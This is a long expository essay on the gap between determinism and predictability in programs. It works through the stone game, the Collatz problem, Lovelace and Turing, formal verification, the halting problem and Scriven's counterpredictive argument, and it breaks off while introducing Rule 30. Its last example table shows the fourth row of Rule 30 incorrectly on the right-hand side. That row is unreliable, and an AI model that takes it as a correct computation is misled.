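# Determined but Not Foreseen: Predictability in Principle and in Practice for Complex Programs and Brain Simulations

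## What it means for an outcome to be determined and to be foreseeable

A process is deterministic when each state and input allow exactly one next state. An outcome is foreseeable when somebody can correctly say what it will be before it happens. In computing, outcomes are often determined but not foreseeable, even to someone who knows the rules. A program of a few lines can determine every digit of its output, yet its author may have no way to learn that output except by running it. This difference matters to anyone responsible for a program's behaviour, whether the program plays games, shuffles cards, simulates nerve cells or holds a conversation.

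Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, explain determinism for software one instruction at a time. Suppose an instruction adds 1 to a variable x. If x held 7 before, it holds 8 afterwards, and every other variable keeps its old value. The description must cover the other variables, because if they could change in some unstated way, it would not determine the new state. When every instruction has a complete description, the starting memory and the sequence of inputs together determine every later state. A program that waits for a keypress is still deterministic, even though nothing in it determines which key the user will press, because the keypress is one of the inputs.

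Real machines meet this standard only with some care. The official definition of the programming language C leaves the effect of some statements to the compiler, which translates C into machine code. Processors also develop faults. When software runs on several processors at once, its result may depend on which finishes first.

### Four questions

Somebody who asks whether an outcome is predictable may be asking any of these:

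1. Is the outcome fixed by the rules, the starting state and the inputs?
2. Can any procedure compute it, given as much time as it needs?
3. Can anyone compute it before it happens?
4. Can these particular people do so, with the information, methods and time they have?

A yes to any question on the list implies a yes to every question above it, but not to any below it. Even when it is clear which question is being asked, a claim of predictability is vague until we specify the predictor, the thing predicted, the information available and the deadline. Two small examples show how much the answer depends on these details.

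### Twenty-one stones

Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. We can analyse the game backwards from its end. A player who faces 1, 2 or 3 stones takes them all and wins. A player who faces 4 has to leave 1, 2 or 3, and loses. A player who faces 5, 6 or 7 can cut the pile to 4 and win. A player who faces 8 has to leave 5, 6 or 7, and loses. The pattern repeats, so a player who faces any multiple of 4 loses. The first player can therefore win by taking one stone, which leaves 20, and then answering each move with enough stones to make the two moves total 4. This keeps the pile at a multiple of 4 until it is gone.

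There are 223,317 different ways to play from 21 stones down to none, but with the rule, a player doesn't have to look through them. The rule works just as fast for a pile of any size. With a billion and two stones, you can tell from the last two digits that dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the winning move is to take two. The rule is a shortcut in the full sense, a way to learn an outcome with much less work than running the process that produces it.

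The outcome here is the game-theoretic value, the result when both sides play perfectly. The rules determine that value, but the result of a game between two actual people also depends on their moves, which are inputs. If the first player carelessly opens by taking two stones, 19 remain, and the opponent can force a win by taking three. An analyst who knows who wins under perfect play may therefore have no idea who will win a particular game.

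### Halve it, or triple it and add one

The second example is a calculation with no players. It starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but 111 from 27, with the numbers climbing as high as 9,232. According to the Collatz conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1. Lagarias (2010) remarks in *The 3x+1 Problem* that the starting number appears to have no simple connection with the numbers that follow from it.

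The figure of 111 comes from running the rule, and no known formula gives it directly. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a standard reference, lists these step counts in entry *A006577*. Its formulas only relate the count to other step counts, such as the number of halvings plus the number of triplings, and most of its programs apply the rule and count the steps. A formula proved to give a finite count for every starting number would also prove the Collatz conjecture, which Vasilyev (2026) still treats as open in *Up or down by half*.

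*Tag-system computation using only powers and principal logarithms* (2026) gives one exact algebraic expression, built from 14 powers and 9 logarithms, that computes a single step, turning any number above 1 into the next number in the run. The expression counts each tripling and the halving that always follows it as one step. It doesn't make the length of a run any easier to predict.

Some stretches of a run have shortcuts. A power of two halves at every step until it reaches 1, so 1,024 takes 10 steps. A number one below a power of two climbs first. For example, 31, which is 2⁵ − 1, reaches 242, which is 3⁵ − 1, after five triplings and five halvings. The run from 27 passes through 31, so anyone who knows the pattern can skip ten of its 111 steps. Programmers who test the conjecture also use tables that jump several steps at a time. A table that jumps k merged steps needs 2ᵏ entries, so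 it soon becomes too large for longer jumps to be practical.

Average run lengths are easier to predict than the length of a single run. In the merged form of the rule, odd and even numbers turn up roughly like heads and tails in coin tosses, and a model built on that assumption gives a typical run of about 6.95 times the natural logarithm of the starting number, counted in merged steps. Lagarias tried a 38-digit number made from the digits of pi, for which the model gives about 600 steps, and the run took 529. The hundred consecutive numbers beginning there produced only four different counts, 529, 659, 678 and 846, in a haphazard-looking order. For 27, the model gives about 23 merged steps, but the run takes 70.

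Proofs about large groups of starting numbers also leave individual outcomes hard to foresee. In September 2026 ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, released Lech Mazur's proof that, once the range is large enough, at least some fixed share of starting numbers reach 1 within a certain limit. The limit, this time in ordinary steps, is 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number, which would be about 34 steps for 27. The theorem gives no quick way to tell whether a particular number is in that share.

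ACM Ubiquity's *The Collatz Mystery* raises the further question of whether any procedure can decide, for every start, if it reaches 1: "Is it even computable?" If a start does reach 1, running the rule will confirm it. A start that never reached 1 would either fall into some other loop or grow without limit. In a loop, the first repeated number would prove that the run never stops. If the numbers grew without limit, the program would run on without ever repeating one, and watching it for any length of time would not settle the matter. Vasilyev reports that computers have confirmed every start below 2⁷¹, about 2.4 × 10²¹. If the conjecture is true, a program that always prints "yes" is correct for every start, so the question is computable in the technical sense, although nobody yet has grounds to trust that program.

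Lagarias describes a rule of the same general type as the Collatz rule, built by the mathematician John Conway, for which no procedure can decide, for every starting number, whether the run ever reaches a power of two. Each step under Conway's rule is as fixed as each step in the run from 27. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that this result does not carry over to the original rule, which is one particular member of the family. The paper conjectures, without proof, that no efficient algorithm can answer certain questions about a run from its starting number alone, which would make the rule a case of computational irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut.

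### What "in principle" can mean

"Predictable in principle" means open to correct prediction by some idealised predictor, and the claim changes with the powers that the speaker grants.

Suppose a predictor stands outside the system, knows its rules and state exactly, and has unlimited time, as in the classic example of Laplace's all-knowing intellect. It can work out the run from 27 step by step, and do the same for any deterministic process over any finite stretch. In this sense, predictability adds very little to determinism. The only questions the predictor may be unable to answer are those about a run with no end, like Conway's, because it works one finite step at a time.

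This changes if the predictor must have the answer before the system does. The rule of four still passes easily, since applying it to a billion stones takes far less time than playing half a billion moves. A person who works through the 3n+1 rule by hand fails, even with perfect arithmetic, because a computer following the same rule finishes first. Pseudo-random numbers are computed by a fixed rule and pass as random in specified tests. The starting value, called the seed, determines the whole sequence. Ladkin and colleagues observe that one could in principle work out a generator's next number by hand from the meaning of its instructions, but that this should take far longer than the generator does. They call such output "resource-constrainedly unpredictable", a useful label because the obstacle is a lack of resources, such as time.

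The predictor may also be part of the world it predicts. A stone-playing machine, for example, could be built to read a forecast of its next move and then do something else. It takes two stones if the forecast is one, and one stone if the forecast is two or three. Its response to each forecast is fixed, yet no forecast shown to it can come true. A forecast it doesn't see can be perfectly accurate. Faster computing doesn't help, because the forecast fails as a result of being shown to the machine. A predictor within the world also needs enough space there to store a description of that world, including itself.

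The same process can be foreseeable on one of these readings and unforeseeable on another. Moving from "an outside intellect with endless time could work it out" to "the engineers could have known" changes both the predictor and the deadline, and each change needs a separate reason.

### Running a copy first

Suppose a program takes ten hours to run on the machine where its result matters, and its owners have another machine that is ten times faster. They start the program on both machines at the same time. After an hour they know the result from the faster machine, nine hours before the slower one finishes. Does learning the result this way count as foreseeing it?

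If "foreseeable" means that someone can compute the outcome before it happens, then running a copy of the program ahead of the original makes its outcome foreseeable. The copy gives the correct answer early enough for its owners to act on it. But it must start in exactly the same state and receive the same inputs, so the method fails when those inputs depend on what people have not yet said or events that have not yet happened. The two machines must also execute every instruction identically, which is not guaranteed because compilers and processors can differ. Finally, the copy must run on a faster machine or start earlier, so if the original already uses the fastest hardware available, the copy needs a head start.

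The copy carries out every step of the original, so it provides no shortcut, and its owners learn its result by watching. Nobody foresaw that result, but it can be used to forecast what the original will do. Running the copy first, as a rehearsal, is enough for an engineer who can run it on Monday to find out what will happen on Tuesday. It doesn't help when the first run is the one that matters, and it may not explain why the result comes out as it does. It therefore seems best to count a rehearsal as prediction and to say each time that the prediction came from a rehearsal.

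### The designer and the observer

A rehearsal requires the code, so someone who sees only a program's behaviour has to forecast from the record of what it has done so far. How well that works varies a great deal. Garland, James and Bradley (2013) tested this kind of forecasting in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*. They measured how hard a processor was working, and how often it failed to find data in its fast local memory, while different programs ran. Their forecasting method found the past moment that most resembled the present one and predicted that the same behaviour would follow.

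The typical error in forecasting memory failures over 4,000 measurements was 0.8 per cent of the signal's range for a three-line loop that fills a table with starting values, and 20 per cent for a speech-recognition program. The error in forecasting that program's processor load was 37 per cent. Garland and colleagues conjecture that complexity alone can overwhelm the underlying determinism. The small loops and the large programs ran on different processor models, however, so the hardware may account for part of the difference. Garland and colleagues also note that a forecast that takes half a second to compute is useless for real-time control of a chip that ticks millions of times a second.

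The designer knows the code and can run it in advance, which is a large advantage but does not guarantee a shortcut. The 3n+1 rule fits in one sentence, yet its author would still have had to count through all 111 steps. An observer can sometimes predict well without the code. Someone who watches a stone-playing program win fifty games may notice that it always leaves a multiple of 4, and can then predict its next winning move. A designer can also know the code but lack other information needed to predict the output. The author of a pseudo-random number generator who has not seen the seed knows exactly how the next number will be produced, but cannot simply rerun the program to learn what it will be.

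## The view that designers can foresee whatever they have programmed

A programmer who has written every rule of a program and knows its starting state and inputs has all the information that determines the result. A natural conclusion is that the programmer can foresee that result, and that anyone surprised by their own program has been careless.

### Complete knowledge

The argument that complete knowledge brings complete foresight is older than computers. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned that because nothing happens without a cause, the present state of the universe is the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all these data. For such an intelligence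 "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

On this account, uncertainty comes from missing information. Laplace gives the example of three urns, A, B and C, one containing only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows only this should put the chance of drawing a black ball from urn C at one in three. If they learn that urn A holds white balls, they should raise the chance to one in two, and if they then learn the same about urn B, they can be certain, even though the contents of urn C have not changed.

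His example of successful foresight was the return of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. It did so on 13 March. A few months of calculation had predicted the end of a 76-year orbit to within about a month.

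The argument seems to apply even better to programs than to comets. An astronomer has to discover the laws of motion and measure positions with imperfect instruments. A programmer has the exact laws, because they are the code, and can set the starting state to any value.

### Knowing how to order it

In 1843, a century before electronic computers, Ada Lovelace made the most famous remark about what programmers know. It appears in the long notes she added to her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine, which was to take its instructions from punched cards, had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

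Lovelace was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine's powers. She claimed that people had to supply the mathematics the engine would carry out, not that they would know the answers beforehand. In the same notes she explained that nobody need have worked a formula through before giving it to the engine, as long as they knew which operations it required. She hoped the engine would settle calculations that people kept getting wrong. For example, astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 quantities in the theory of the moon's motion, and these agreed exactly on only 101 of them.

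Her most detailed example was a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers. *An Enchantress of Number?*, a 2024 reassessment of her mathematics, explains that these numbers come from the terms of an infinite series. The engine would compute each number from the ones before it. Twenty-five operation cards were enough to continue the sequence to any length, because the engine could repeat a group of eleven operations. The sequence begins 1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30, 5/66, and somebody could write all 25 cards correctly without knowing that the next number is −691/2730.

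Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and computer pioneer, brought Lovelace's remark into modern computing. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, traces his use of it to a dispute over the phrase "electronic brain". Hartree objected to the phrase in a 1946 letter to *The Times*, arguing that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In a 1949 book he quoted Lovelace to strengthen the point, but added that her words did not rule out equipment that would "think for itself" or learn, and called the possibility a stimulating and exciting question. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) reproduced this qualification in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

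He was blunter on BBC radio in May 1951. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports him telling listeners that a machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", even when it modifies its own program, because the programmer has had to think out those modifications too. He then gave Lovelace's words as "the machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform". He added the "only", which turns her description of how much the engine could do into a limit, although her denial that it could originate anything already implied some limit.

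Even this version does not claim that designers know the results. Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, describes Hartree as valuing the new machines for their unprecedented speed and expecting people to use them in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. People would not need fast calculation if they already had the answers. Lovelace and Hartree both held that the thinking in a program comes from people, but it does not follow without further argument that designers can foresee what their programs will do.

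### A proof that covers every run

The best modern argument comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, usually with software that checks each step of the proof. A program that plays the stone game shows how one proof can cover every run. The program moves first from 21 stones and takes one, leaving 20. It then repeats this loop, in which k is the number of stones the opponent takes:

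```
pile = 20
while pile > 0:
    read k                   (1, 2 or 3)
    pile = pile - k          (the opponent's move)
    pile = pile - (4 - k)    (the program's move)
```

The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop returns to its top. Here the invariant is that the pile's size is a multiple of 4.

1. The invariant is true at the start, because 20 is a multiple of 4.
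2. Each round preserves it. If the pile is a multiple of 4 and not yet empty, it holds at least 4 stones. The opponent takes k and the program takes 4 − k, which is also 1, 2 or 3 and therefore a legal move. Together they remove 4 stones, so the pile is a multiple of 4 again.
3. The loop ends, because the pile shrinks by 4 in every round and cannot do so for ever.
4. The program wins. A round begins with at least 4 stones and the opponent can take at most 3, so the opponent can never take the last one.

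The opponent has three choices in each of five rounds, so there are 243 possible games. The proof covers them all without listing any, because k stands for whichever number the opponent picks. With a billion and two stones, the same four steps would cover 250 million rounds. Computer scientists write a step like the second as a Hoare triple. Ladkin and colleagues explain that a Hoare triple consists of a condition on the memory before an action, the action itself, and a condition on the memory afterwards.

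The third step is often the hard one. Nobody has found a quantity that shrinks so dependably under the 3n+1 rule, and no method can settle the question for every program, because the halting problem is undecidable.

The best-known verified system of real importance is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs on a machine may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code always follow an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. They used the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale, stating invariants for the kernel's internal records and proving that every operation preserves them and does only what the specification allows. Since each operation leaves the kernel in a state from which the next can safely begin, the guarantee covers any sequence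 of requests from other programs, however long. If the proof's assumptions hold, it also follows that no request can crash the kernel.

This is foresight about runs that nobody has carried out, but it came from the proof rather than from writing the code. The proof took about 20 person-years, far longer than writing the kernel, and exposed more than a hundred faults that the kernel's programmers had written and testing had missed.

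### What such a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the property someone chose to state. The proof for the stone game doesn't limit how long the program takes over a move, so it would also hold for a version that paused for a week each time. The stated property may also be the wrong one. Many people play the game so that whoever takes the last stone loses. The same program would lose every game under that rule, although the proof that it always takes the last stone would still be correct.

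Even a correct proof of the right property may reveal little about the output. Ladkin and colleagues give the example of a program that starts with x at 0.534, applies a short formula to it a very large number of times, and then sets y to 1 if x is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. It is trivial to prove that y will be 0 or 1, but for some settings of the formula it is practically impossible to predict which. With those settings the formula is chaotic, so the slightest difference in x grows until it changes the result. Because computers round numbers, even running the program cannot establish the mathematically correct answer.

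Every proof also rests on assumptions. This one assumes that k is 1, 2 or 3, but the loop above never checks. If the opponent takes five stones, the program takes minus one, which puts a stone back, and an opponent who takes four when four are left wins. The proof also assumes whole numbers of any size, which the machine doesn't have. If it stores the pile in eight bits, it can hold nothing larger than 255, so it stores a starting pile of 257 as 1. The program then takes one stone, finds that the pile is zero and stops as the winner, with 256 stones still on the table.

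Hardware can also fail intermittently because of temperature or humidity, as Ladkin and colleagues note, even when the proof is sound. The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the processor, the compiler and some hand-written machine-level code worked correctly, although later work checked the compiled code as well. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory the operating system had barred them from reading. On such a chip, a program could read protected data even if the kernel had set every permission correctly.

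When somebody has stated and proved a property of a program, and the hardware behaves as assumed, verification does let the designers know in advance that every run will have that property. But they know this because they have a proof, and most programs do not come with one.

### Turing's surprises

Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950, a year after Hartree's book. He thought the most direct form of her objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He explained that he often calculated too little to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurry. He might assume that two voltages were equal, for example, and forget the assumption by the end of the experiment.

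Turing's failure to foresee some results is weak evidence against the designers' view, because he was busy and a defender can reply that he would have foreseen them with more care. He also mentioned a short program whose replies he defied anyone to predict, but he was challenging only observers who had not seen the code.

Turing traced the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that when someone learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He called this assumption useful in many circumstances, but false. Philosophers now call a reasoner who would satisfy it "logically omniscient". Laplace gave his imagined intelligence this power by making it vast enough to analyse everything it knew, and he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Programmers can know a program's rules and starting state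 as fully as that intelligence knows the laws and state of the universe, but they cannot work out the consequences as it could.

Max Newman, a mathematician at Manchester, explained in the same 1951 radio series why programming makes this gap so wide. If a machine needed 100,000 written instructions to do 100,000 operations, he said, the person preparing them might as well do the sums by hand. Computers are useful because a few instructions can produce a very long calculation, mainly by repetition, so the programmer writes a loop without working through each repetition. Jones quotes Newman's conclusion that even the author of a program of moderate length may be unable to predict its course, and that people should treat Lovelace's dictum "with some reserve".

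Whether any of this refutes Lovelace depends on whether she meant that we must know how to order the operations or the results. Her remark holds for operations, since the author of the 25 cards knew exactly which additions and multiplications to order. It would be false if she meant results, because the engine can produce −691/2730 without anyone knowing how to order that number. Her notes fit the reading about operations much better. In his own talk in the series, which Jones also quotes, Turing accepted that a machine can do only what we order it to perform, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. He denied that we must know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be". This refutes the inference from "we wrote the rules" to "we know the results", but Lovelace had not made that inference.

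Lovelace's denial that the engine could originate anything is a separate matter from whether its results can be foreseen. Turing said in the same talk that if a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated it. But the product of two long numbers may be unexpected without being original, and Lovelace had allowed for unexpected results. She suggested that people might invent arbitrary laws for series and use the engine to compute numbers they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement".

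Turing had better arguments on this point that do not depend on surprise. He asked who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. He also argued that if any digital machine could think for itself, the Analytical Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed, because it was a universal computer. This second argument depends on whether a digital machine could think for itself. Turing hoped that machines that learn would show that one could, and he expected their teachers to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them.

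## The view that some determined outcomes cannot be foreseen even in principle

Turing attributed some of his surprises to haste, so they do not show whether a programmer with unlimited patience could foresee everything a program will do. Some mathematicians and philosophers have argued that patience would not be enough. One argument is that no procedure can answer certain questions for every program. Another is that a forecast can become false because the thing it describes reacts to it. A third is that nobody can find the outcome of some processes with less work than running them. These arguments rest on different assumptions about the predictor and support conclusions of different strength, though people often merge them.

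### The halting problem

A halting checker, H, would be a program that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p would eventually stop when run on x. With H, anyone could learn whether a given starting number reaches 1 under the 3n+1 rule, however long the run. Turing published the argument that rules out such a checker in 1936. His version was about machines that print digits forever, and other logicians gave it the usual modern form, about halting, in the 1950s.

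The argument supposes that H exists and uses it to build another program, D:

```
D(p):
    run H on program p with input p
    if H reports "stops":        loop for ever
    if H reports "never stops":  stop
```

A program can take its own text as input because the text is only data. Programmers routinely use a compiler to compile its own source code, for example. The next step is to run D on its own text.

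1. If H reports that D stops on this input, D loops for ever, so H is wrong.
2. If H reports that D never stops on this input, D stops, so H is wrong again.

H has no other possible answer, so no program can do what H was supposed to do. Any real checker must give a wrong answer or no answer for at least one program and input.

The proof assumes that programs can use as much memory as they need, that the predictor is a procedure a computer could carry out, and that the predictor has to be right about every program. Under those assumptions, faster hardware and cleverer code would not make such a predictor possible.

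No single method can determine whether a program will stop for every program and input, but this doesn't mean that the outcome of any particular program is unknowable. For a single program and input, a one-line program that prints the correct answer is a perfect checker, just as always printing "yes" may be correct for the 3n+1 rule. The difficulty also arises only for runs with no time limit, since anyone can run a program for a million steps to see whether it stops by then.

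Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, mention a consequence that does concern individual programs. For every formal system (a set of axioms with rules of proof), there is a program that never stops, although the system cannot prove this. One example is a program that checks every possible proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the program runs for ever. Most mathematicians still expect it to, because they have long used the axioms without finding a contradiction.

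### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost any other question about a program's results. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof shows that a checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem. For example, someone with a checker for the property of printing 0 for every input could use it to find out whether program p stops on input x. They would write a new program, q, which runs p on x, discards the result, and then prints 0 whatever its own input was. If p stops on x, q prints 0 for every input; otherwise, q never prints anything. Checking q would therefore show whether p stops on x. The same construction works for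 other properties if q ends by imitating a program that has the property, instead of printing 0. When a program that never prints anything has the property, the construction uses the opposite property instead.

Questions about a program's text or running time can still be easy to answer. A procedure can count the lines, or check whether the program finishes on a given input within a thousand steps. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, such as the proof that the stone-playing program always wins. Engineers who build verification tools accept that these will sometimes give no answer, and programmers can make this rarer by writing loops that obviously end.

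### Machines with limited memory

Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so the proof's first assumption fails. A machine with n bits in total, including those that record its place in the program, can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it is deterministic and receives no new input, it will repeat the same cycle for ever once it returns to an earlier state. Within 2ⁿ steps, it must therefore either stop or start to repeat, so anyone who watches it for that long can tell whether it will ever stop.

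A neater method needs no counting. The predictor runs two copies of the machine, one at twice the speed of the other. If the machine never stops, it ends up repeating a cycle of states, and the two copies are eventually in the same state at the same moment. The predictor needs room for both copies, which is more memory than the machine itself has. A larger machine can therefore determine whether a machine of limited size will stop, but the limited machine cannot run this test on itself, so the method does not contradict Turing's argument.

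An 8-bit machine has only 256 states, so the test is easy. With 300 bits, about enough to store 37 letters of text, the bound is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A computer that took 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the rate of the largest supercomputers, would need 2 × 10⁷² seconds to go through them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Many programs stop or repeat long before they reach the bound, but a general method must also work for any that don't. Whether a real machine will ever stop is therefore decidable, but the only method sure to work on every machine would take far too long for one with 300 bits.

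### A device that reads its own forecast

D makes H wrong by running H on D's own text and then doing the opposite of what H predicts. The stone-playing machine that reads a forecast of its next move does much the same, without needing an endless run or unlimited memory. An even simpler device has a slot and a lamp. A forecaster enters 1 in the slot to predict that the lamp will be on in one minute, or 0 to predict that it will be off. A single electronic part, an inverter, then sets the lamp to the opposite of the prediction.

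Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the problem as an equation, where P is the forecast and A is the action. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the device makes A = not-P. Together these require P = not-P, which has no solution.

More knowledge doesn't help the forecaster. Suppose it knows exactly how the inverter works and has a standing instruction to enter 0 whenever it can find no consistent answer. Anyone, including the forecaster, can then work out that the lamp will be on. But the forecaster cannot enter 1, because that would turn the lamp off. The whole sequence is determined, and the forecaster can know what will happen, but it cannot enter a correct forecast.

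### From Popper to Scriven

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical physics, a predicting machine could not fully predict its own future. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise his arguments, such a machine cannot describe its own activity of describing, cannot hold enough information about itself, and cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question, taken from Gödel's work, about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the first two problems concern limits on information, which they set aside by allowing a predictor of any power. They add that a better machine could respond to the consistency question by printing an error message, which would be easy to predict. Popper's arguments give good reason to think that a finite machine will have difficulty predicting itself, but they do not identify an event that every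 predictor must get wrong.

In 1960, Donald MacKay, who worked on the brain and information theory, applied the problem to people. Suppose an observer examines your brain and predicts that you will choose tea. The prediction is based on the state of your brain before you hear it. If you heard and believed the prediction, your brain's state would change, and the prediction might no longer follow. MacKay concluded that your choice remains "logically indeterminate" until you make it. Rummens and Cuypers object that he would count a prediction as true only if it stayed true whether or not anyone revealed or believed it. That requirement is too strict, because revealing and believing a prediction are physical events that can change what happens. If the observer says nothing and you choose tea, the prediction was true.

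Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to close off this escape into secrecy. He noticed that people often work out a forecast that nobody has told them. An insurance agent who turns down a driver's application shows that he expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care and prove him wrong. Scriven generalised the example to a predictor and a chooser who satisfy three conditions:

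1. The chooser has at least two options and picks among them rationally.
2. The chooser wants to falsify the prediction more than he wants any particular option.
3. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and can work out its consequences before the deadline.

Suppose the information correctly implies that the chooser will take option A. The chooser can work this out too, so he takes another option, which makes the implication false. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," contrasting this case with ordinary ones in which a forecaster can succeed by keeping the prediction secret.

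He thought the argument worked equally well for computers, because it is easy to program one to act against predictions and to give it the same information as its predictor. He concluded that even if determinism is true, not every system is predictable in principle. He still held that the choice has a cause, which an observer could identify afterwards. He also noted that someone with five options can be sure of proving at most four predictors wrong, because a fifth might name the only option left.

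### How much calculation each side needs

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor must calculate enough to forecast the chooser, who is also calculating, while the chooser must calculate enough to reproduce everything the predictor did. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does.

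Suppose each side can work out what the other will do only if it has at least twice as many steps. A predictor with three million steps can then forecast a chooser who has one million, and a chooser with seven million can reproduce that predictor's work and defy it. But they cannot both finish in the same contest, because they cannot each have twice as many steps as the other. If the chooser runs out of steps first, he never learns the prediction and it comes true, whereas a predictor that runs out first can only guess.

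Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser it cannot predict, but they deny that this means there could be a chooser no predictor could predict. Making the chooser's calculations unlimited doesn't establish the stronger claim, because the predictor's could be unlimited too. Neither would then ever finish unless Scriven's premise happens to be true, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

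Scriven's position is not entirely clear. In one passage he compares his result to Gödel's theorem, under which each stronger system of axioms leaves some new statement unprovable. He says that each increase in knowledge similarly brings new predictions that cannot be made. Lewis and Richardson could accept something close to that. His claim that certain behaviour is "absolutely unpredictable" goes further, and their objection to it seems right.

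The objection does not affect the lamp. As Rummens and Cuypers explain, there is no contest over calculation once the forecaster must reveal a forecast at a fixed time before the action. The inverter needs only the forecast, which is a single bit, and doesn't have to reproduce the reasoning behind it. The lamp therefore falsifies any forecast, however powerful the forecaster, but only if it receives that forecast.

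### Forecasts that escape

Suppose a second observer watches the lamp through one-way glass. She sees the forecaster enter 0, knows about the inverter, and writes "on" in a notebook. The lamp comes on. Her forecast cannot affect the lamp, because nothing connects the notebook to the slot. The device also could not calculate her correct forecast and do the opposite, because the forecast would then be wrong.

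Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between forecasters inside and outside the system by counting equations. For an insider, the laws and the starting state already determine both the forecast and the action, so requiring the two to match adds a condition that may not hold. The system's laws do not determine an outsider's forecast, so it can always match the action. Their outsider is outside the whole physical universe, but in practice a forecaster often needs much less isolation. Astronomers who calculate Jupiter's position exert a gravitational pull on the planet, but the effect is far too small to spoil the result. Similarly, an engineer can forecast what a program will do on one machine by running it first on a second, as long as nobody enters the result into the first machine.

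Even a published forecast can be correct, depending on how people or machines respond to it. A device that can only switch a lamp on or off can respond to a forecast in four ways: always switch the lamp on, always switch it off, copy the forecast or reverse it. Only the device that reverses the forecast makes every forecast false. Rummens and Cuypers expect forecasts that affect their own subject to fail in general, but in this simple count the other three devices each allow at least one correct forecast.

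The same dependence occurs in elections. The economist Herbert Simon had argued that a pollster who knows how voters will react to a forecast can sometimes publish an exact one that comes true. If publishing a forecast of f per cent gives the candidate 66 − f/5 per cent of the vote, then a forecast of 55 per cent will be correct. Scriven answered that voters' reaction may change abruptly at 50 per cent, when the candidate first appears to be winning and some supporters desert. Suppose the candidate gets 48 per cent after any forecast above 50, and 52 per cent after any other forecast. Then no published forecast can be correct, although the pollster could still make a correct one and keep it private.

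Philosophers call this problem the paradox of predictability, and they still disagree about what it means. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if Laplace's all-knowing intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a device of this kind, which would not be hard to build. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the paradox is worse than earlier writers realized and that their solutions are inadequate. The distinction between an insider and an outsider at least removes any contradiction with determinism. If the intelligence belongs to the same world as the device, the laws that fix the lamp also fix what the intelligence enters in the slot, and nothing guarantees that the two will match.

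### Rule 30

The third argument allows the predictor to know everything relevant and to keep its forecast secret. It also asks only about a finite run. The best-known example is Rule 30, which the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram began to study in the early 1980s. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour together according to a fixed rule. Each new cell depends on the three cells above it, to the left, directly above and to the right. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, gives the rule as

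new cell = left XOR (centre OR right),

where 1 means black and 0 means white. The new cell is black if the left cell is black or if at least one of the other two is, but not if both of these are true. Starting from one black cell, the first rows are as follows, with dots for white cells that the pattern has not yet reached:

```
row 0    . . . . . 1 . . . . .
row 1    . . . . 1 1 1 . . . .
row 2    . . . 1 1 0 0 1 . . .
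row 3    . . 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 . .
row 4    . 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 .
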